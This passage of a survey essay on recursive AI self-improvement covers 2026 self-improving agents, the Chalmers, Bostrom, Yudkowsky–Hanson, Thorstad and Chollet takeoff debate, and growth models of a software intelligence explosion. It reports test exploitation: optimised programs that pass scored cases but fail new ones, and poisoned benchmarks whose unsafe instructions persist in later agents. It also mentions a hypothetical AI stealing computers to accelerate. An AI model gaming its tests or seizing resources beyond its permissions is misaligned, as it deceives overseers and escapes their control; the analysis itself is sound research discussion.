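A fair test would start with two copies of the same agent, give one the original improver and the other the revised improver, allow both the same budget, and compare their later gains. Liu and colleagues describe two such tests, with different results:

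- **AIDE²** is a system that rewrites an AI research agent. Its developers took one of the research agents it had produced and used it in place of the original improver. After three runs of 50 steps with each, the average scores were about 0.780 and 0.782, so the test found no clear difference.
- **MetaRSI-v1** can change its data, its scaffold, its model and the policies that govern those changes. In the second round of improvement, it gained 7.2 points with a revised improver and 4.9 points with the original. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7.

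MetaRSI-v1 is the strongest 2026 system on this measure. Its revised improver produced about 27% more progress over five rounds, which is good evidence that a system can become a better improver. But the gains shrank from round to round with both improvers, and the comparison doesn't count the resources used to revise the improver. An explosion would require the gains to grow or each round to take less time. Five rounds is the longest comparison of this kind in the survey, so none of the surveyed work shows that the advantage lasts for dozens of generations.

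### Why the gains level off

A better scaffold helps a language model use the abilities it has, but it adds much less once the tools are good enough. On Polyglot, eighty rounds of self-modification raised the Darwin Gödel Machine's score from 14.2% to 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any self-modification, raised the first agent's score slightly more, to 32.0%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the improved scaffold added only 1.3 points.

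The scaffold mattered far more on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues switched both agents to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The first agent's crude editing tool was probably a bigger handicap there, because the tasks often involve changes to several files in a large program. A poor scaffold can prevent a model from using much of its ability, so fixing it can produce large early gains, but these don't reliably predict what will happen once the obvious problems are gone.

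*SIA* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to write a fast kernel for a calculation used in predicting protein structure. Changes to the scaffold made the kernel 1.14 times as fast as the starting version before progress stalled. The system then switched to updating the model's weights, and the speedup reached 14.02 times, because training had taught the model programming patterns suited to the chip being used. The result shows that changing the weights can end a plateau, but the test covered one narrow task, and a model that has learned to write faster kernels hasn't necessarily become better at improving AI.

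In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out that training can also cause model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. They also cite experiments in which language models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few attempts, and often got worse without outside information about which answers were right. Code suits self-improvement because running it can provide that information.

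### Exploiting a flawed test

A self-improving program gets better at whatever its test rewards, even if its designers intended something else. In an early example, one of EURISKO's rules got itself credited with other rules' discoveries. The same problem still occurs in much stronger systems.

*Metal-Sci* (2026) used leading language models to speed up scientific programs on an Apple computer, then tested the results on cases left out of the scoring. GPT-5.5's version of one program, a three-dimensional Fourier transform, ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on the scored cases but 0.23 times as fast on the new ones. Claude Opus 4.7 made another program 10.6 times as fast, but the new version gave wrong answers at a problem size outside the scored set. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 sped up the same program without this error.

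A program can exploit its tests without any intention to cheat. If a loop keeps whatever scores highest, it will keep a program that works only on the test cases, and later rounds will build on the mistake. Testing on new cases catches many such errors, as long as the results don't feed back into the search.

The Darwin Gödel Machine faced a similar risk because o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements, and could have suggested building the answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. They also took the agent developed on SWE-bench and tested it on the full Polyglot set, which had not been used to develop it. It scored 28.9%, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the improvement was real.

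A fixed test becomes less informative as agents approach a perfect score, but a system that can revise its own test can raise its score by making the test easier. Liu and colleagues recommend checking any revised test against an independent standard. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tampered with the benchmark of a self-modifying coding agent and got the agent to adopt unsafe instructions. Later versions of the agent kept the instructions even after the researchers restored a clean benchmark. This suggests that correcting a test may not be enough to correct the programs it helped to select.

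### Can a system improve what it can't represent?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang suggest a deeper reason why self-improvement levels off: language models don't have an accurate enough picture of themselves. Their July 2026 argument builds on von Neumann's threshold for machines that build other machines. Von Neumann concluded that a machine able to reproduce itself needs a working mechanism and a description of the whole machine. By analogy, they propose that a system's improvements can keep compounding only if it has introspection, meaning that it can simulate its own operation, work out what to change and predict the effect. Without introspection, it has to rely on shallow changes and outside tests.

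Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can obtain its own full code and use it like any other data. This avoids the infinite regress of a description that must contain a description of itself. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use the same technique to construct a program that simulates itself and can use the simulation to evaluate and modify its own code. They prove that such a program can in principle modify any part of itself, and that it is equivalent, in a precise sense, to a Gödel machine.

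Today's language models fall well short of this. They can sometimes monitor and report on their own reasoning, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call "quasi-introspection", but there is no evidence that they have a complete description of their weights and how those weights produce their behaviour. An agent such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can read all of its scaffold, so it has a good description of the part it changes, but not of the language model that does most of its reasoning.

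It is mathematically possible for a program to have complete self-knowledge, but this doesn't prove that self-improvement will fail without it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang present introspection only as a "candidate necessary condition" for improvement that is complete and fully autonomous. They have no way to measure how close a model is to the threshold. They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so even a system with perfect self-knowledge would sometimes have to test its changes.

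Poor self-knowledge is more likely to make self-improvement slow and expensive than to rule it out. MetaRSI-v1 became better at making improvements by experimenting, and people invented better ways of doing science without knowing how their own brains are wired. But a system that can't predict which changes will work has to try many that don't, as autoresearch did when it ran 700 trials to find 20 improvements.

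## The argument that self-improvement leads to a fast takeoff, and its critics

Self-improving programs have so far run into diminishing returns. People who expect a fast takeoff think this will change once AI is as good at designing AI as people are. The clear logical structure of their argument makes it fairly easy to see where it could fail.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher Chalmers set the argument out carefully in 2010. In simplified form, it goes:

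1. People will create AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. They will do it by a method that someone can extend, which will soon produce AI more intelligent than any human.
3. An increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.
4. So the first AI above the human level can design a better one, which can design a better one still, until there is superintelligence.

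Chalmers defined superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He added that "defeaters" such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system could stop the process. He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater.

He gave two main reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Even so, he said in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades.

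Whether the second premise holds depends on the method used to create human-level intelligence. Having children is one such method, but getting better at it doesn't produce greater intelligence. Copying a brain into software has a similar problem, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is much easier to extend, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies have produced successive generations of language models this way.

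Chalmers calls the third premise the proportionality thesis, and the conclusion depends on it. If every AI is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the AIs keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designer.

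The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this possibility as an objection. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers answered that his definitions already excluded it, because each AI in his sequence must be more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. This makes the argument valid but doesn't show that anyone could build such a sequence. Chalmers accepted that his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

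His evidence for the thesis was thin. He argued that small differences in design ability can lead to large differences in what people design, and gave the example of Alan Turing, who helped create the computer while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two good objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

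A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences came up with a parody that shows the same weakness. A "superteacher" would be better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this, partly because a teacher can't enlarge a pupil's brain. The comparison isn't exact, because an AI designer can give its successor more hardware or a different architecture. But the parody has the same form as Good's original argument, so an argument of this form proves very little on its own.

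Even if all three premises are true, they don't guarantee a fast takeoff. By "soon", Chalmers meant within decades. To get shorter times, he needed another assumption, that AI above the human level would run on hardware much faster than a brain. He quoted an extreme version from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time. Since the researchers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before then, but computers could still become much faster.

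### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the problem in terms of effort and difficulty in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Thorstad gives his formula as:

**rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. While people do all the design work, hiring speed mostly limits how fast design effort can grow. Once the system does the work itself, every gain in its intelligence also adds to the design effort.

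For example, suppose that a system has an intelligence of 100 units, supplies 100 units of design effort a year, and upgrades itself at the end of each year. If one unit of intelligence costs 10 units of effort, the system gains 10 units in the first year and starts the second year with 110 units of effort. What happens next depends on the recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
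|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 161 | 259 | 418 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 180 | 613 | 1.6 million |

With constant recalcitrance, the system grows by 10% a year, like compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system applies more effort every year, but improvement gets harder at the same rate, so it gains exactly 10 units a year. The system improves itself in all three cases, but only falling recalcitrance produces an explosion within these 15 years.

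Bostrom's model of an explosion assumes that recalcitrance falls in this way. As Thorstad describes the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, exceeds a thousand times its starting level within 18 months, and then becomes infinite. Bostrom thought the takeoff would most likely last between minutes and years.

His main evidence for falling recalcitrance came from the history of computing. He supposed that a system's capability had been doubling every 18 months while the effort put into it stayed roughly constant, which would mean that each unit of improvement took less effort than the last. But Thorstad points out that economists estimate chipmakers needed about 18 times as much research effort to keep up the same pace of doubling. This evidence points to rising recalcitrance, at least for hardware.

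Bostrom also argued that an AI could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, running on more computers or, if it began as a simulated brain, having the simulation quickly simplified. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. Bostrom suggested that a single clever insight might be all that separates ordinary software from superintelligence, which is possible, but he gave no evidence that such an insight exists. The formula is a useful way to organise the debate, but Bostrom's evidence doesn't show that recalcitrance would fall.

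### Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff

Yudkowsky had tried to give such evidence in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which took place on blogs in late 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that very rapidly improves itself.)

Yudkowsky's central idea was that nothing in history has fully improved the thing that does the improving. Evolution has produced more and more complex animals, but apart from a few inventions such as sex, the animals haven't changed how evolution works. Human culture, his example of weak self-improvement, has sped up progress while leaving the brain much the same. He thought an AI that could rewrite all of its own thinking would add a new source of acceleration, making past growth rates a poor guide to what it would do.

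In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that human evolution shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If blind trial and error could keep improving brains at a fairly steady rate, he reasoned, researchers who became more intelligent as they worked should speed up.

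Yudkowsky's second argument was based on brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could have gone to something else, such as the immune system. Yet human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If better mental "software" had made extra brain tissue less useful, he reasoned, brains would have stayed small or shrunk. He concluded that better software had made larger brains more worthwhile.

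This is decent evidence against the idea that every small gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware, but weaker evidence for an explosion. It comes from a single line of descent and measures success in having offspring rather than intelligence. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that the pressure to become more intelligent probably increased as humans evolved, so improvement could have stayed steady even if each gain was harder than the last. And some steps may be much harder or easier for engineers than they were for evolution.

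He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to explain what an explosion would require. A chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows by itself if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of just 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which gave the team plenty of time to shut it down.

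The team had that time because a small fraction of the neutrons, about 0.6%, came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the example shows the difference between how much improvement each improvement leads to and how long it takes, both of which matter for AI. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like a reactor that depends on delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky expected an AI to begin with faster options, such as rewriting its code and renting or stealing computers.

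He therefore thought that most self-improving AIs would either get stuck or take off. In his view, an AI could also improve itself steadily for a time, but it would soon take off. He expected the biggest jump when AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. He was much less sure how long the rest would take, and gave a range from seconds to years.

### Hanson's case for many small innovations

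Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself and plans to go on improving them until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this could work.

The closest real example Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help to build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people used them. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its inventions hadn't made it dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few brilliant ideas, and those small insights usually come from a large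 community of people who build and use the tools.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, because the mouse helped people work but didn't make their brains any better at inventing the next tool. This is a real difference between Engelbart's team and a self-improving AI, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson, because an AI might also need thousands of small insights, and one project might not find them all.

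Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have increased growth far more than anything since. Inventions like writing and science should come next, with much smaller effects. But farming and industry seem to have sped up growth by about as much as the arrival of humans did. Writing can't explain farming, since few early farmers could write and what people wrote didn't help with crops. Hanson thought people should test a new theory on familiar cases before using it to predict something as strange as superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked which theories, tested only on the world before humans, would have predicted humans. Hanson admitted there might not have been enough evidence to predict them.

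According to Yudkowsky, Hanson also expected fast growth, predicting that the world economy would double every month to every year once machines could replace human workers. They disagreed mainly about who would benefit. Hanson expected the growth to spread across many companies and AIs that traded with one another, while Yudkowsky thought a single project could leave everyone else behind.

Ideas usually spread, which is why the most advanced country doesn't pull steadily further ahead. China, for example, has grown faster than Australia by importing existing knowledge. But early humans left chimpanzees behind, because chimpanzees couldn't copy human genes. An AI project could be in either position. If rivals can copy its improvements within weeks and each improvement takes months, the whole field will advance together. But if the leader's AI improves quickly enough, even a seven-day lead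 could become decisive.

Yudkowsky expected most projects to use designs too different for them to share improvements easily. But he respected Hanson's argument that this could change, and noted that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code. This moved him "significantly" towards thinking that many AIs might advance together, although he still considered a single winner more likely.

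### What large trained models have changed

Each side can find some support in the language models of the 2020s. Yudkowsky was right that AI would be general. He understood Hanson to be predicting many specialised AIs, none of them more capable overall than a person. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI could do biology research like a human unless it could also learn many other jobs, just as no economy could make toasters and nothing else. A single language model can now write software, translate documents and help with biology.

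In 2013 he also suggested that an explosion might start when someone applied an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that "don't entirely fail to scale". Companies have built their models in much this way, but no explosion has followed yet.

Hanson was closer to the truth about where progress comes from. Large language models came from many improvements in chips, data, algorithms and engineering that a large research community made over many years. No small team pulled ahead with a secret insight, and several companies have reached similar levels of capability within months of one another. However, the field is less open than the economy Hanson had in mind, because the leading companies keep many of their methods secret and few competitors can afford the necessary computers.

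The pace of progress has also been closer to Hanson's expectations. It fits well with a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which researchers steadily push an AI up to average human ability because it can't yet understand itself well enough to take over the work and already uses a huge amount of hardware. Yudkowsky considered this scenario less likely and said it would count against him "to some degree".

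His theory did rule out the next part of that scenario, in which the programmers steadily improve the AI until it is somewhat more intelligent than any person, without an explosion. That prediction hasn't had a clear test. AI has contributed to work on famous mathematical problems, but people still direct most of the research at AI companies. If the models overtake the best AI researchers and progress continues at the same steady pace, Yudkowsky's view will be much harder to defend.

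### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Growth that seems fast may still be far too slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even doubling every two years, it would take 20 years.

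Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible" in the working paper (2022) and "undersupported" in the later version. The later claim is weaker but easier to defend, because it means only that supporters of an explosion haven't proved their case, not that they are wrong.

Yudkowsky answers that the sceptics are also making a prediction. Anyone who rejects an explosion has to believe that something will prevent it, he argues, and that belief needs evidence too. This is fair, but predicting thousandfold growth still requires more evidence than predicting that growth will slow down, as it usually does.

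A better reply is to defend a smaller claim. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. That would be enough to cause most of the dangers people worry about, and it doesn't require AI to surpass humans as far as humans surpass mice. Thorstad says that some weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration, so his argument about the burden of proof has much less force against them.

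Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first and the ones that remain are deeper and harder to fool. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars they spent on research. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject and not from who is studying it.

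This is probably true, but it addresses only difficulty, which is half of Bostrom's formula. A drug company doesn't get more scientists each time it discovers a drug, whereas a self-improving AI would get better researchers each time it succeeded. Thorstad warns that even small increases in difficulty compound over many rounds, but so do small increases in research ability. The gain in each round will grow if research ability rises faster than difficulty, and shrink if it rises more slowly. Thorstad shows that difficulty usually rises, but not that it would rise faster than an AI's research ability.

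Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, and says that even one could halt an intelligence explosion. If a program takes ten hours to run and an AI makes nine of those hours almost instant, the program still takes an hour, so speeding up that part can never make the whole program more than ten times as fast. Building factories, mining materials and generating electricity would hold back hardware in a similar way.

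The arithmetic is correct, but even with a limit of tenfold, AI research at ten times its present speed would be a very big change. People also look for ways around bottlenecks. In 2017, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast, with the same ability to run computers but no new laboratory experiments, might speed up progress by a factor of only 50. If he is right, even a severe bottleneck can leave room for a large acceleration.

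Thorstad's other general point is that fast growth eventually runs into the laws of physics. Yudkowsky agrees, but replies that a supernova has a maximum temperature too. A limit makes AI safe only if it is close to the human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence. Yudkowsky and Chalmers have the better argument here. Thorstad also argues that faster hardware has produced only modest gains in performance, which would make recalcitrance rise even more steeply.

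### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the machine-learning library Keras, raised a different kind of objection in a 2017 essay. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay and answers it point by point.

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a person with great potential born 10,000 years ago couldn't have learned physics. Most human knowledge is in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone wouldn't make much difference. If it did, Chollet thought, people with exceptionally high IQs would have far more control over the world than they do.

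He supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied that the real world has patterns, so some problems are more common than others. If a coin has landed on heads 150 times and tails 75 times, a simple rule can put the chance of heads next time at about two thirds, and the same rule works for a coin with any other bias. A person can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which the rule would miss. Some ways of thinking are therefore more general than others in the real world, and the theorem doesn't show that people are the most general thinkers possible.

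Chalmers had already shown that the argument needs only an ability that helps a system create others with more of that ability, as programming does, and that also tends to improve the abilities people care about. So even if Chollet is right that there is no general intelligence, programming ability could still grow explosively. Whether scientific or political ability would grow with it is a separate question.

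Yudkowsky's answer about very intelligent people is also convincing. Einstein's brain was about the same size as everyone else's and ran at the same speed, so we can infer little from the differences between people about a mind that is 100 times larger or much faster. His favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying human games, and became far better than any human.

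But Go is an easy case for Yudkowsky's argument, because the computer can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who has won. A program that designs drugs has to wait for experiments, and one that designs language models has to wait for training runs. AlphaGo Zero shows that human ability isn't an upper limit, but it doesn't show how fast an AI could learn when it needs information from the outside world.

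The more useful part of Chollet's argument is therefore about bottlenecks. In *François Chollet*, an interview on the AI Podcast, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. On this version of his view, the environment slows an explosion, and how much it does so is an empirical question.

### Has science grown only in a straight line?

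Chollet's main evidence is the history of science. In an earlier blog post, *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) wrote that the number of scientists had been growing exponentially for centuries, recently about tenfold every 50 years, and that computers had become vastly faster. Yet in his judgment, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. Science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools and ideas. He argued that if all that extra effort produces only steady progress, we should not expect a self-improving AI to cause an intelligence explosion either.

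Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had progressed at a steady rate, but blamed human institutions. New scientists have to spend years learning what others already know, and large groups of people don't work together very efficiently. AI systems could copy knowledge directly, so they might avoid some of these problems. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems don't grow that way. Both may be right, because the value of goods and the importance of discoveries are different things. There is no agreed unit for scientific progress, so it is hard to say whether it has been linear.

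Chollet also built a simple mathematical model to explain why progress slows. In the model, a scientific field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, all with the same amount of effort available, and each chooses the most valuable combination of discoveries they can make with it. On average, the first researcher scores 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246.

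Chollet concluded that each researcher's impact falls exponentially. He then applied this to an AI that uses its discoveries to improve itself, and found that the AI's rate of progress would fall towards zero. He accepted that progress could be exponential for a while first, if the AI had enough big discoveries to make.

The three scores don't support his conclusion. In an exponential decline, the score would fall by the same percentage each time. The second researcher scores 61% less than the first, but the third scores only 21% less than the second. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 grow roughly with the square root of effort, so four times the effort would give about twice the progress.

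If progress grows with the square root of effort, the effort needed for each further unit of progress rises in proportion to the progress already made. The middle row of the table above shows this case, in which the AI gains the same amount every year until it starts to run out of discoveries. Under the same relationship, exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress, so it wouldn't explain why scientific progress has been linear. Chollet described the model as something from "a random blog" and said that someone would need to check it against data. The model is mainly useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the exact rate at which discoveries get harder.

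### Which disputes turn on numbers

Logic can settle only a few of these disagreements. The rest depend on quantities that someone would have to measure:

| Question | Logic or numbers? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Must an endless series of better AIs lead to superintelligence? | Logic | No, because the gains can shrink towards a limit |
| Does the "no free lunch" theorem rule out superhuman AI? | Logic | No, because the real world has patterns that some minds can use better than others |
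| Does the growing difficulty of research prevent an explosion? | Numbers | How fast difficulty rises compared with the AI's research effort |
| Do bottlenecks prevent an explosion? | Numbers | How much of the work AI can't speed up, and how quickly it can find alternatives |
| Would one project leave the others behind? | Numbers | How fast the leader improves compared with how fast its rivals can copy it |

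## When the feedback loop speeds up: the growth equations

Bostrom's formula divides design effort by difficulty but doesn't specify how fast either grows. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion supply these rates with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how new ideas make an economy more productive. The result depends mainly on two numbers: how much adding researchers speeds up research, and how quickly good ideas run out.

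### The equation, one term at a time

Software quality, *A*, is the quantity that grows. It can be measured by how little computing it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so if *A* was 1 in 2019, it is about 700 now.

Suppose that a team of fixed size makes the software better by the same percentage every year. Its quality then grows like compound interest:

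**dA/dt = A**

Here dA/dt is the rate at which *A* changes. (To keep things simple, this equation and the next two omit a constant that only sets the unit of time.)

A real team finds the easy improvements first. An exponent, β, represents how quickly ideas get harder to find:

**dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup>**

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find and growth continues as before. If β is 1, the team improves the software by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

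The last ingredient is research labour, *E*, which has its own exponent:

**dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>**

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number makes progress only 1.74 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate one another's work or have trouble coordinating.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>. This is a version of Bostrom's formula, with effort on top and difficulty underneath. Each doubling of the workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, and each doubling of software quality divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>. The two effects cancel out if software quality doubles λ/β times for every doubling of the workforce. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or *r*.

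While people do the research, *r* affects how fast software improves but doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. If *r* is 0.5 and a company doubles its research staff every year, its software doubles in quality every two years as long as the hiring continues.

### Letting AI do the research

Once AI does all the research, better software also adds research labor. Chan and colleagues consider two ways this could happen. If *A* measures how efficiently a trained AI runs, doubling it lets a company run twice as many copies on the same computers. If *A* measures how efficiently a company can train an AI, a higher *A* makes the researchers more capable instead of more numerous. They then have to assume that each new researcher does the work of more old ones in proportion to the gain in *A*, which they admit is questionable.

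In both cases *E* is proportional to *A*, so *E = kA* for some constant *k*. Putting this into the equation gives:

**dA/dt = c × A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>**, where c = k<sup>λ</sup>

The percentage growth rate is now c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>. As the software improves, this rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since *r* is λ/β, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

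Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the difference without any algebra in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation. A software intelligence explosion is one that happens through better software alone, with no new hardware.) They imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two AIs on the same computers. The next doubling requires more papers, but there are now two AIs to write them:

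| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed if the number triples each time | Time taken | Papers needed if the number rises by half each time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

In both cases, ideas get harder to find and the number of AIs keeps doubling. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, *r* is about 0.6 and the process fizzles out. If each needs one and a half times as many, *r* is about 1.7, the doublings keep getting shorter, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. Progress would be steady if each doubling needed exactly twice as many papers as the last.

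Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that doesn't require AI to do all the work. Better software affects the pace of further improvement directly, usually by leaving harder problems, and indirectly, by making AI more capable and therefore more useful to researchers. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in the pace of improvement when software gets 1% better. Progress accelerates on its own if the two elasticities add up to more than 1. With full automation the sum is 1 + λ − β, so the condition is again λ > β. But if people still do much of the research, the indirect effect is weaker, and the sum may be below 1 even when λ > β.

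Ord also uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β, which can cause confusion. His *r* and the ratio λ/β pass 1 at the same point, but away from that point they are equal only if β is 1. In the faster of the two cases in the table, the ratio is 1.7 and Ord's *r* is 1.4.

### From steady progress to ten times the speed

Chan and colleagues use the equation to estimate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from research on three areas of AI, and assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace for training efficiency. The calculation then goes like this:

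1. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.39</sup>, or about 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. It takes about 8.5 doublings for the growth rate to increase tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

At that point the software is 512 times as good as when the process began, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

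The result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally expect it to be at most twice as fast. If λ is 0.8 and nothing else changes, *r* falls from 1.39 to 0.79, and each doubling takes about 16% longer than the last:

| Doubling | Time taken if λ = 1.40 | Time taken if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
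| Second | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 6.0 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 8.1 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 14.4 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 78 months |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Chan and colleagues, because the historical data constrain the ratio of λ to β better than either number separately. If λ is 0.8, β is probably lower than 1.01 too. With λ at 0.8 and *r* still at 1.39, each doubling would take 86% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster after about 28 months instead of 17. An unrealistic λ therefore makes the timing unreliable but doesn't refute the argument for acceleration.

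Even if *r* is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while. In an example from Forethought, *r* is 0.7 and automation has already cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress is slowing, but the software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year, at a time when AI can already do the work of expert researchers. If *r* is 3 instead, the four doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

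### Estimating r from the history of AI research

We can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, because the same equation describes human researchers. If progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought makes a very rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of programmers in the United States grew by about 7% a year, so *r* was about 4. Forethought advises taking that number "with an especially large grain of salt".

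Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made more careful estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error) and language models. Chan and colleagues averaged the resulting exponents. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published each year in each field, and results by existing estimates of how fast training had become more efficient. They started with a wide range of possible values for λ and β and gave more weight to the values that best fitted the data.

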